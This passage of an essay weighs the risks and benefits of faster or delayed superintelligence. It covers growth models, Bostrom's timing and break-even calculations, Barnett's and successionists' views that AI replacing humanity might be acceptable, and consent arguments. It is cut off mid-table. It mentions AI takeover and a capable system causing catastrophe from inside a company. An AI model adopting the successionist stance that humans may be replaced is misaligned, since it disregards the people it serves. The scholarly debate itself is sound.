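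The case for speed also requires protective technologies to speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Accelerating technology alone then reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. This matters for AI because a company can train a new model much faster than a legislature can write a law or an international agency can hire inspectors.

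Finally, the larger benefits of growth require governments to strike a sensible balance between income and safety. In a forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected to an earlier version of the model on the grounds that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, however rich they are. According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considered that version the best argument for a time of perils but doubted that more work on safety would be enough, or that governments would behave as well as the model assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

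In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it they must choose between faster growth and greater safety.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies to AI the distinction between having a technology and inventing it. Slowing down does not by itself make each new step less dangerous, and it adds months in which existing models could do harm. Delay therefore helps only if developers use it for productive safety research. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company first puts all its computing power into safety, then resumes its original path of development with any spare computing power still going to safety. The risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with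 75 per cent at full speed. The 75 per cent comes from a forecasting group's worked example, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The comparison therefore shows how much could depend on that research, but not that a real pause would work.

### Barnett's case against longtermist delay

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks governments should not base AI policy at all on calculations about the distant future. He points out that nobody chooses a housing policy or starts a war because of its expected effects in a billion years. Experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy even twenty years ahead. Barnett concludes that governments should judge AI by its effects on people now alive, which he expects to be enormously positive.

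The usual reply is that extinction is an exception. Most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to trace, but if everyone dies, we can confidently predict that no people will exist in a thousand years. This answers Barnett's point about extinction itself, but it does not show that delaying AI prevents extinction. He rightly insists that advocates of delay must show that delay would change the outcome and not just the date.

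Barnett's more original objection is that Bostrom's argument fits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might survive and build their own civilisation. Barnett thinks this would be terrible for eight billion people, but not necessarily for the universe. He suspects that people who treat it as the loss of all future value are favouring their own species.

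He would then weigh the eight billion lives at risk against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, while about 600 million people die in a decade. The comparison favours speed only if AI would prevent a good share of those 600 million deaths.

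Critics reply that AI systems might not be conscious, or might pursue goals that produce nothing of value. Barnett answers that nobody knows, and that an AI civilisation could as easily turn out better than a human one. But his argument works only if the two are almost exactly equal in expected value. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90 per cent as much as a human one, preventing the replacement would preserve a tenth of the future's value. On Bostrom's assumptions, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would then still be worth a million years of delay.

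If AI civilisations were likely to be better, the same arithmetic would imply that humanity should be replaced. A guess about machine consciousness can therefore reverse the conclusion. This is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic, as Barnett does, but it does not show that only the present generation matters. People can care about their grandchildren's world without estimating how many people might eventually live in space.

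### Whether stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, use Bostrom's reasoning to argue for building advanced AI. They point out that an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Without advanced AI, they argue, humanity may never cure ageing, settle other stars or protect itself from every natural disaster. If a society that stagnated for ever achieved only a millionth of what was possible, the loss would be almost as great as if it had died out.

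Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives this argument some support. A society that stopped developing technology would keep its nuclear weapons. If its risk of being destroyed stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

But a ban on superintelligence would not stop other technology. As with the duty to cure disease, the argument works only if superintelligence is the only route to the goal, not just the fastest. Even if human scientists with less capable tools took 10,000 years longer, the delay would be trivial by Bostrom's reckoning, though not for patients.

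The argument also depends on the words "for ever", because a later generation can repeal a ban, whereas extinction is irreversible. If the future would last a billion years, a century-long ban would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by even a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. The main danger is that a temporary ban might become permanent, for instance because the government enforcing it became too powerful to remove. Anyone who takes the stagnation argument seriously should therefore care a good deal about how a ban could end.

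Stagnation and extinction are very different for people alive today. Under a permanent ban, they would keep their lives and families, although some would miss cures they might have had. The claim that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction depends on an impersonal view of value.

### A duty to create successors

A few people in the AI industry take such reasoning to an extreme and welcome the replacement of humans by AI. Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The computer scientist Richard Sutton said that AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humans, according to openparliament.ca.

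Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticised this view in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He calls it "successionism" and distinguishes two arguments for it. Accelerationists such as Guillaume Verdon want more intelligence and energy use in the universe, and regard superhuman AI as the next stage of evolution. Utilitarians want more wellbeing. If AIs could be happier than humans, and far more of them could live on the same resources, total wellbeing would be greatest if AIs got everything.

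The evolutionary argument is weak. A species may displace another because it survives better, as rats have on many islands, without making the world better. And if succession is inevitable, as Sutton has said, nobody needs a duty to bring it about.

Hendrycks considers the utilitarian argument more dangerous because it appeals to compassion. He cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee humans even that share. He also fears that if utilitarians thought AIs would use power better, they would hand it over against voters' wishes.

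Hendrycks has weaker evidence that these ideas influence AI companies. He relies on personal ties between staff and the effective altruism movement, and on estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction for moral reasons and about 5 per cent for evolutionary ones. Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of the people he names endorse extinction. Effective altruists have also spent years trying to prevent it.

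Hendrycks's main argument against utilitarianism is that its conclusion is appalling. That is some reason to doubt the theory, but it isn't decisive, since impartial morality also appalled many slave owners. He proposes Eigenism as an alternative, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those a person is more closely connected to. This explains why parents may put their children first and why humans need not give way to happier machines. It also seems to let people favour their own nation or sex, and critics have challenged him on this.

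A utilitarian can reject a rush to create AI successors. An AI with the wrong goals might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, or that suffer. A utilitarian who wants AIs to flourish therefore needs alignment to be solved first, and could wait a century for the solution while losing almost nothing on Bostrom's scale.

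## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

Barnett's comparison between the lives AI might save and those it might end implies a threshold for when delay is worthwhile.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 per cent. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A two-year pause that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent would allow 120 million deaths and prevent an expected 164 million.

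If AI would prevent only some deaths, the threshold falls in proportion, to 0.37 percentage points if it would prevent half of them and 0.07 if it would prevent a tenth. AI probably wouldn't prevent them all, since people also die in wars and accidents, and of diseases that already have cheap cures.

The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases and gave them each ten more years, but did not stop ageing, they would gain a quarter of the roughly 40 years that extinction would take from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then cut the threshold to a quarter, or less than 0.2 percentage points. If AI did stop ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the threshold would stay at 0.7 percentage points.

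### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for higher incomes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, relies on a utility function, which is a formula for how a person's wellbeing depends on consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Death counts as zero wellbeing. The constant ū reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing never rises above ū, however much people consume.

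In one version of the problem, a society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If consumption starts at 1, wellbeing starts at 6.

With γ at 1, growth adds 0.1 to wellbeing every year. The risk costs 1 per cent of wellbeing, which is 0.06 at first. Running the AI is worthwhile until wellbeing reaches 10, when the risk costs as much as growth adds. That takes 40 years, and over those years the chance of extinction adds up to 33 per cent. Higher values of γ give very different answers:

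| γ | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls sharply because people soon have most of what money can give them. With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, so people would be risking something very valuable for a small improvement. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) gives similar figures for an AI that carries a one-off risk. The acceptable risk is 33 per cent when γ is 1 and 2 per cent or less when it is 2 or 3. He points out that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and wonders whether AI entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people.

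The acceptable risk rises again if AI also lengthens life. Even with γ at 3, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent if AI would halve death rates. An extra year of life keeps its value, unlike an extra television, because it is another whole year of living. Suppose people die at a rate of 1 per cent a year and discount future years by another 1 per cent. Halving the death rate raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to about 67, which is enough by itself to justify a 25 per cent risk.

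Jones reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so only the total risk matters. That is true for someone who cares only about staying alive, but many people would also care that AI could kill a whole family, country or species at once, which cancer never does.

Such results can be fragile. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) let society pause AI as well as run or stop it. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected version showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

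A society can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5 per cent of national income every year.

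Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce AI risk, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if the model gives no weight to future generations. The model is weakest on how much safety the money would buy, because nobody knows whether a trillion dollars of research would halve the risk or barely change it.

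### Bostrom's break-even risk

In 2003, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. He reached a very different conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considered only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a healthy person who doesn't play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something.

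His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L1 the number they would have if it went well. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect (1 − x) × L1 years. That is more than L0 as long as

x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

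The break-even risk depends heavily on L1, the number of years people would have left with superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom has said that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on this basis would be misleading. The figure is only the level of risk below which a launch raises average life expectancy. The choice of launching now or never is also artificial. He notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

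### How long to wait

The second model asks when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. At 10 per cent a year, for instance, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no more than

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

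where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the speed of safety progress in continuous form. Above that level, another year of research prevents more expected deaths than the wait costs. Bostrom's m0 is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and his m1 is 1/1,400. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the launch should happen once the risk is down to about 19 per cent.

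Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. This table gives the best delay for different starting risks, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year throughout:

| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
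| Life after launch also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because most of the benefit would come centuries from now. It also lowers the break-even risk in the first model from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy counts as about 33 years and 40 years counts as about 18. When the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best policy without discounting is to launch immediately, and with discounting it is to wait 29 years.

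A better life after the launch shortens the delay, but only up to a point. Once nearly all the value lies after the launch, making that life a thousand times better barely changes the delay, because the delay then depends mainly on the chance of living to see it.

The last refinement accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin between dying now and doubling the years they have left. Bostrom uses the same kind of curve for years of life that Jones uses for consumption, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with that preference would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39 per cent chance of immediate death to double the rest of their life. Anyone who finds that too risky should want to wait longer than the table suggests.

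The best delay is longest when safety research is slow but still worth waiting for. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and nobody needs to wait long. Waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress, so in the basic model the best choice is then to launch immediately, even at a 95 per cent risk.

A launch at the best time can still be extremely dangerous. In the version with all three refinements, a society that starts with a 50 per cent risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the risk at launch is 48 per cent.

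### Reaching capability fast and deploying slowly

Bostrom next drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects research to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25 per cent over the following year, and much more slowly after that. Together, the first two stages roughly halve the risk.

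If such a system already existed and carried a 20 per cent risk, the best pause before launch would be 1.3 years. At a 5 per cent risk, it would be 3.6 months. Bostrom assumed that the fast stages end at exactly these points, so his assumptions largely determine the length of the recommended pause. His reasons for expecting a windfall are plausible, but nobody has measured how big it would be or how long it would last.

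Bostrom also considers what happens if society can speed up the period before a capable system exists. Suppose that period would normally last five years, that safety would improve by 5 per cent a year during it, and that the starting risk is 20 per cent. The best plan is then to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than with neither the rush nor the pause. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, however, rushing no longer helps.

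Bostrom's advice resembles Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter and has the same weakness. His model leaves out the benefit of the rules and inspectors that governments could prepare before a capable system exists.

It also assumes that a system does no harm until someone launches it. Bostrom acknowledges that development may be gradual, with no single launch. A company might already be using a very capable system for its own research during the pause, and the system could cause a catastrophe from inside the company. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would also probably fall behind its competitors, since Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

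In another model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction fails a test only 20 per cent of the time. Even tests this weak improve the outcome, because developers can launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In a second scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. These gains depend on decision-makers being willing to delay when a test goes badly.

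### Who gains from haste

People's interests conflict in ways the averages do not show. Someone dying of cancer at 75 may have only a few months to wait for a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for safer technology. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and often less time. Many philosophers also hold a view called prioritarianism, that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom concludes that this view favours launching sooner than his tables suggest, though he does not calculate how much sooner.

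Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, the young have a great deal to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

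The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's. The prioritarian argument also requires the poor to receive the new treatments. Suppose only 1 per cent of people received them and lived for 1,400 years, while everyone else still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk would be 25 per cent. At that risk, 99 per cent of people would face a one in four chance of death and gain nothing. A prioritarian would reject that launch, even though it raises the average.

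### Future people and other wishes

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper for leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was shocked that he mostly favours rushing. Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal view to future work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies his calculations encourage. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late.

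Bostrom has answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is his own view all things considered. He thinks its implications are still worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view, because it may be part of a more plausible view. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion, which states without this qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A failed operation kills one patient, whereas a failed launch would also kill people who had refused the treatment and prevent all later generations from being born.

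Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that earlier generations could have used Bostrom's reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. The break-even formula supports his point. A generation with 40 years left would have raised its life expectancy by accepting a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of extinction, which would have prevented everyone alive today from being born.

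Even a modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the delay in Bostrom's basic timing model. One commenter rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 per cent, and people alive today could still expect another 1,008 years on average, down from 1,120. The commenter called the method crude, but it shows that existing people would lose little, by the model's own standards, from a much longer wait.

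Häggström also complains that Bostrom counts years and quality of life but not most of what people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the online discussion, saying that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. That argument covers only people alive now, and he concedes that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

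People disagree about how strong that wish is. One participant pointed out that birth rates are falling, that politics is mostly about the living, and that people in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when the question was simple. But in the same research, people did rate it that way when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Häggström expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life if it carried even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

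Another critic pointed out that Bostrom treats the probability of doom as equivalent to the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that egalitarians may object to such unequal outcomes, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. The second reply would not defend a company that launched a system it knew might kill everyone, because launching it goes beyond letting technology advance.

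In Bostrom's models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some participants feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Adding even a small chance of a life worse than death to the models would lower the acceptable risk.

### The numbers that matter most

The case for haste depends mainly on ending ageing. Bostrom told one critic that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety still improving by 10 per cent a year, the best delay would rise from 8 months to nearly 11 years if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

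The argument is also weaker if other medicine could slow ageing first. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but says progress so far has been slow.

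The death rate he assumes before the launch is a bigger problem, because it is clearly too high for short delays. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The actual figure is 0.7 per cent, since most people are young or middle-aged and their risk of death rises only later in life. Over the next decade, far fewer people would therefore die while waiting than his model implies.

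If his formula uses the actual death rate, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, not 19. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay then rises from 8 months to about 10 years, even after allowing for the ageing of today's population. This correction doesn't depend on concern for future generations or doubts about 1,400-year lives. It doesn't affect the 97 per cent figure, which depends only on total life expectancy.

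The speed of safety research is much harder to estimate than the death rate. Researchers can count papers or measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they can't tell from either how much the chance of extinction has fallen. A year of research that removed a tenth of a 20 per cent risk would save about 160 million expected lives, well above the 60 million people who could die because of the year's delay. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would save 16 million, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

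The starting risk is just as uncertain. Bostrom's tables cover risks from 1 to 99 per cent because he does not commit to an estimate. In his basic timing model, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should launch immediately, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should wait more than nine years.

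## Whether developers may impose the risk on everyone

Knowing the exact risk, and that an AI launch would lengthen the average life, would not settle whether a company may take that risk with other people's lives. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds are excellent, but AI developers have asked almost none of the eight billion people they would put at risk.

### The taxi driver and the AI company

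Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a passenger and two close relatives in a taxi. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström assumes any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

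Häggström names three differences between the driver and Altman, and thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint. First, the driver's passengers know the risk, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Second, far more is at stake with GPT-5, which might do much more good than saving five minutes but might also kill eight billion people. Third, unlike Altman, the driver asks permission.

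The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support him, because the benefits grow along with the possible harm. And with the jump, a passenger with 40 years to live would lose about five months of life on average to save five minutes, so they could reasonably refuse without appealing to any principle about consent.

The case is harder when jumping gives everyone better odds than waiting. Suppose everyone in the taxi has swallowed poison, the antidote is across the bridge, and waiting would give each of them a 10 per cent chance of dying. A driver with time to ask the passengers should still do so and let out anyone who refuses, but an AI developer cannot exempt anyone from the risk.

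Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead even though the report on the question ended by calling for more work. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that then.

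The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2 per cent per release, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. People's limits also differ, so a company that launches at a 2 per cent risk imposes that risk on people who would accept none.

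### When one person may put another at risk

The simplest rule is that people must agree to a risk before anyone imposes it on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. A risk of extinction makes all three conditions hard to meet. Nobody can tell people how large the risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who thinks it is effectively zero. Consent is hard to call voluntary when people who refuse cannot avoid the risk. Roughly three in ten people are also under 18, many of them too young to make the decision.

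As *Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk* explains, it is generally accepted in medical research that people who cannot consent should face only low risks, unless the research might benefit them directly. A child with leukaemia might come under that exception, but a healthy child has much less to gain from a quick AI launch.

But nobody could live by a rule that required consent to every risk, because driving to work puts strangers in slight danger. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that if everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. Hansson thinks that if people have no veto, their say in the decision should not be called "informed consent". Häggström accepts that informed consent, an idea from medicine, does not transfer well to large engineering projects, and asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections.

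Another approach starts from people's rights. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy holds that some risks require the consent of the person who bears them and others do not, and that at least sometimes a person who imposes a risk must compensate anyone it harms. Compensation works well for a chemical plant, whose owner can pay the neighbours after a leak, but after an extinction no victims, companies or courts would remain. A developer could compensate people in advance, for example by giving everyone shares, but anyone who thought the compensation too low would still have to bear the risk.

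McCarthy also says that governments may punish people for imposing certain kinds of risk. Punishment is more useful than compensation against the risk of extinction, because a government can punish a company before any harm occurs.

A third approach is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed. On this view, an act is wrong if any set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections by each person's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be (*ex ante*) or by the losses that people actually suffer (*ex post*).

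Suppose ten million people receive a vaccine that kills one in a million but prevents a disease that would kill one in ten thousand. *Ex ante*, everyone has good reason to accept the vaccine. *Ex post*, about ten people die, and each has a powerful complaint. The vaccine is still defensible, because without it about 1,000 people would have died, each with an equally powerful complaint.

A strict *ex post* test would ban flying, because crashing planes occasionally kill people on the ground and no passenger's convenience matters as much as a victim's life. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that the *ex ante* test, by contrast, cannot explain why victims should be compensated. If everyone had good reason to accept the practice beforehand, the people it later harms seem to have no complaint.

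The choice between the two tests matters less for extinction. In the vaccine case, some deaths are almost certain although each person's risk is tiny. In an extinction everyone dies, so if each person faces a 10 per cent risk, the chance that someone will die is also 10 per cent. The two tests then give similar answers, provided that *ex post* contractualists give less weight to unlikely losses. They must, because otherwise they could not let anyone cross a street, which Häggström notes has some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that leads to a global catastrophe.

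Contractualism also leaves out much of what people fear about extinction. It considers objections one person at a time, so a 10 per cent risk to everyone is no harder to justify than the same risk to one person who stands to gain as much. It also recognises no objection on behalf of people who would never be born.

### An 80-year-old and a 10-year-old

A regulator who applied the *ex ante* test would allow a risky activity only if it left nobody worse off in expectation. The decision would therefore depend on whoever has the most to lose, rather than on the average effect.

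Take an 80-year-old with 10 years left and a 10-year-old with 70. Suppose first that AI would cure enough diseases to add ten years to each life, and that launching it carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. Then suppose that it would end ageing and give both of them Bostrom's 1,400 years. In that case, assume that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 5 per cent, and that the 80-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of living that long. Their expected remaining years are:

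| Choice | 80-year-old | 10-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | 10 | 70 |
| Launch now, AI adds ten years | 16 | 64 |
| Launch now, AI ends ageing | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Launch in ten years, AI ends ageing | About 540 | About 1,340 |

If AI adds only ten years, the launch adds six years to the 80-year-old's life expectancy and takes six from the child's. Their average life expectancy doesn't change, but the child has good reason to object. The 80-year-old would gain from a launch at any risk below 50 per cent, and the child only at a risk below 12.5 per cent. If AI would end ageing, both would prefer launching now to never launching, but the child would do better to wait and the 80-year-old would not.

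Illness and poverty also give people reason to hurry, as Bostrom argued. Investors have a different reason, because they could profit from a launch before it cured anyone. A developer could guarantee treatment to everyone, which would answer poor people who feared missing the cure, but the healthy child's objection would remain until the risk fell.

Some people would refuse life extension, perhaps for religious reasons, and would gain little however low the risk. If their objections count, the *ex ante* test comes close to giving everyone a veto. A regulator that overrules them because most people would gain is no longer applying the test.

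### Objections to requiring consent

A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, and a patient who might have lived with a cure discovered by AI could reasonably object to it. Consent alone therefore cannot settle the matter, since some people will object to whichever policy a government chooses.

The two objections are not equally strong, however. A dying patient may volunteer for an experimental drug because the danger falls on the patient, but may not impose that danger on the neighbours. Being entitled to rescue doesn't usually entitle someone to endanger others. This reply is much weaker if the danger is slight, because a government that blocks a nearly safe cure resembles the man who holds back a lifeguard.

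Governments never get unanimous consent either. Legislatures set speed limits knowing that a lower limit would save lives, and people who voted against the government still have to share the roads. But those people had a vote, can try again at the next election, and have some protection from the courts. Nobody elected the head of an AI company, and extinction would leave no chance to correct the decision. Even a US election would exclude most of the people at risk, since Americans make up only about 4 per cent of humanity.

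Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like this. The 2026 American midterm elections came a little closer, but in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe the prominent issue in major races as the data centres that run AI rather than extinction.

Developers can also argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the system anyway. Häggström thinks this belief partly explains the companies' behaviour, and cites Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". But he denies that the belief excuses them, since people who always reason this way produce the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

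The argument has some force if a careful company would replace a reckless one. If a company launches a system with a 15 per cent risk in place of a rival's system with a 20 per cent risk, it does some good. But if both systems launch and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 32 per cent. The industry's history suggests that new companies mostly add to the field. By Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI, but all four companies went on competing. The argument also gives a company no reason to oppose a law that would stop its rivals too.

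### What the public and AI researchers say

Companies sometimes suggest that people consent to AI by using it. Surveys are a more direct way to learn what people want. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked Americans about "superhuman AI", described much as superintelligence is usually defined. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) compared support for a ban with support for other policies. The Pew Research Center asked about the pace of development in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), as did the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in polling that Ortutay and Sanders report.

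| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
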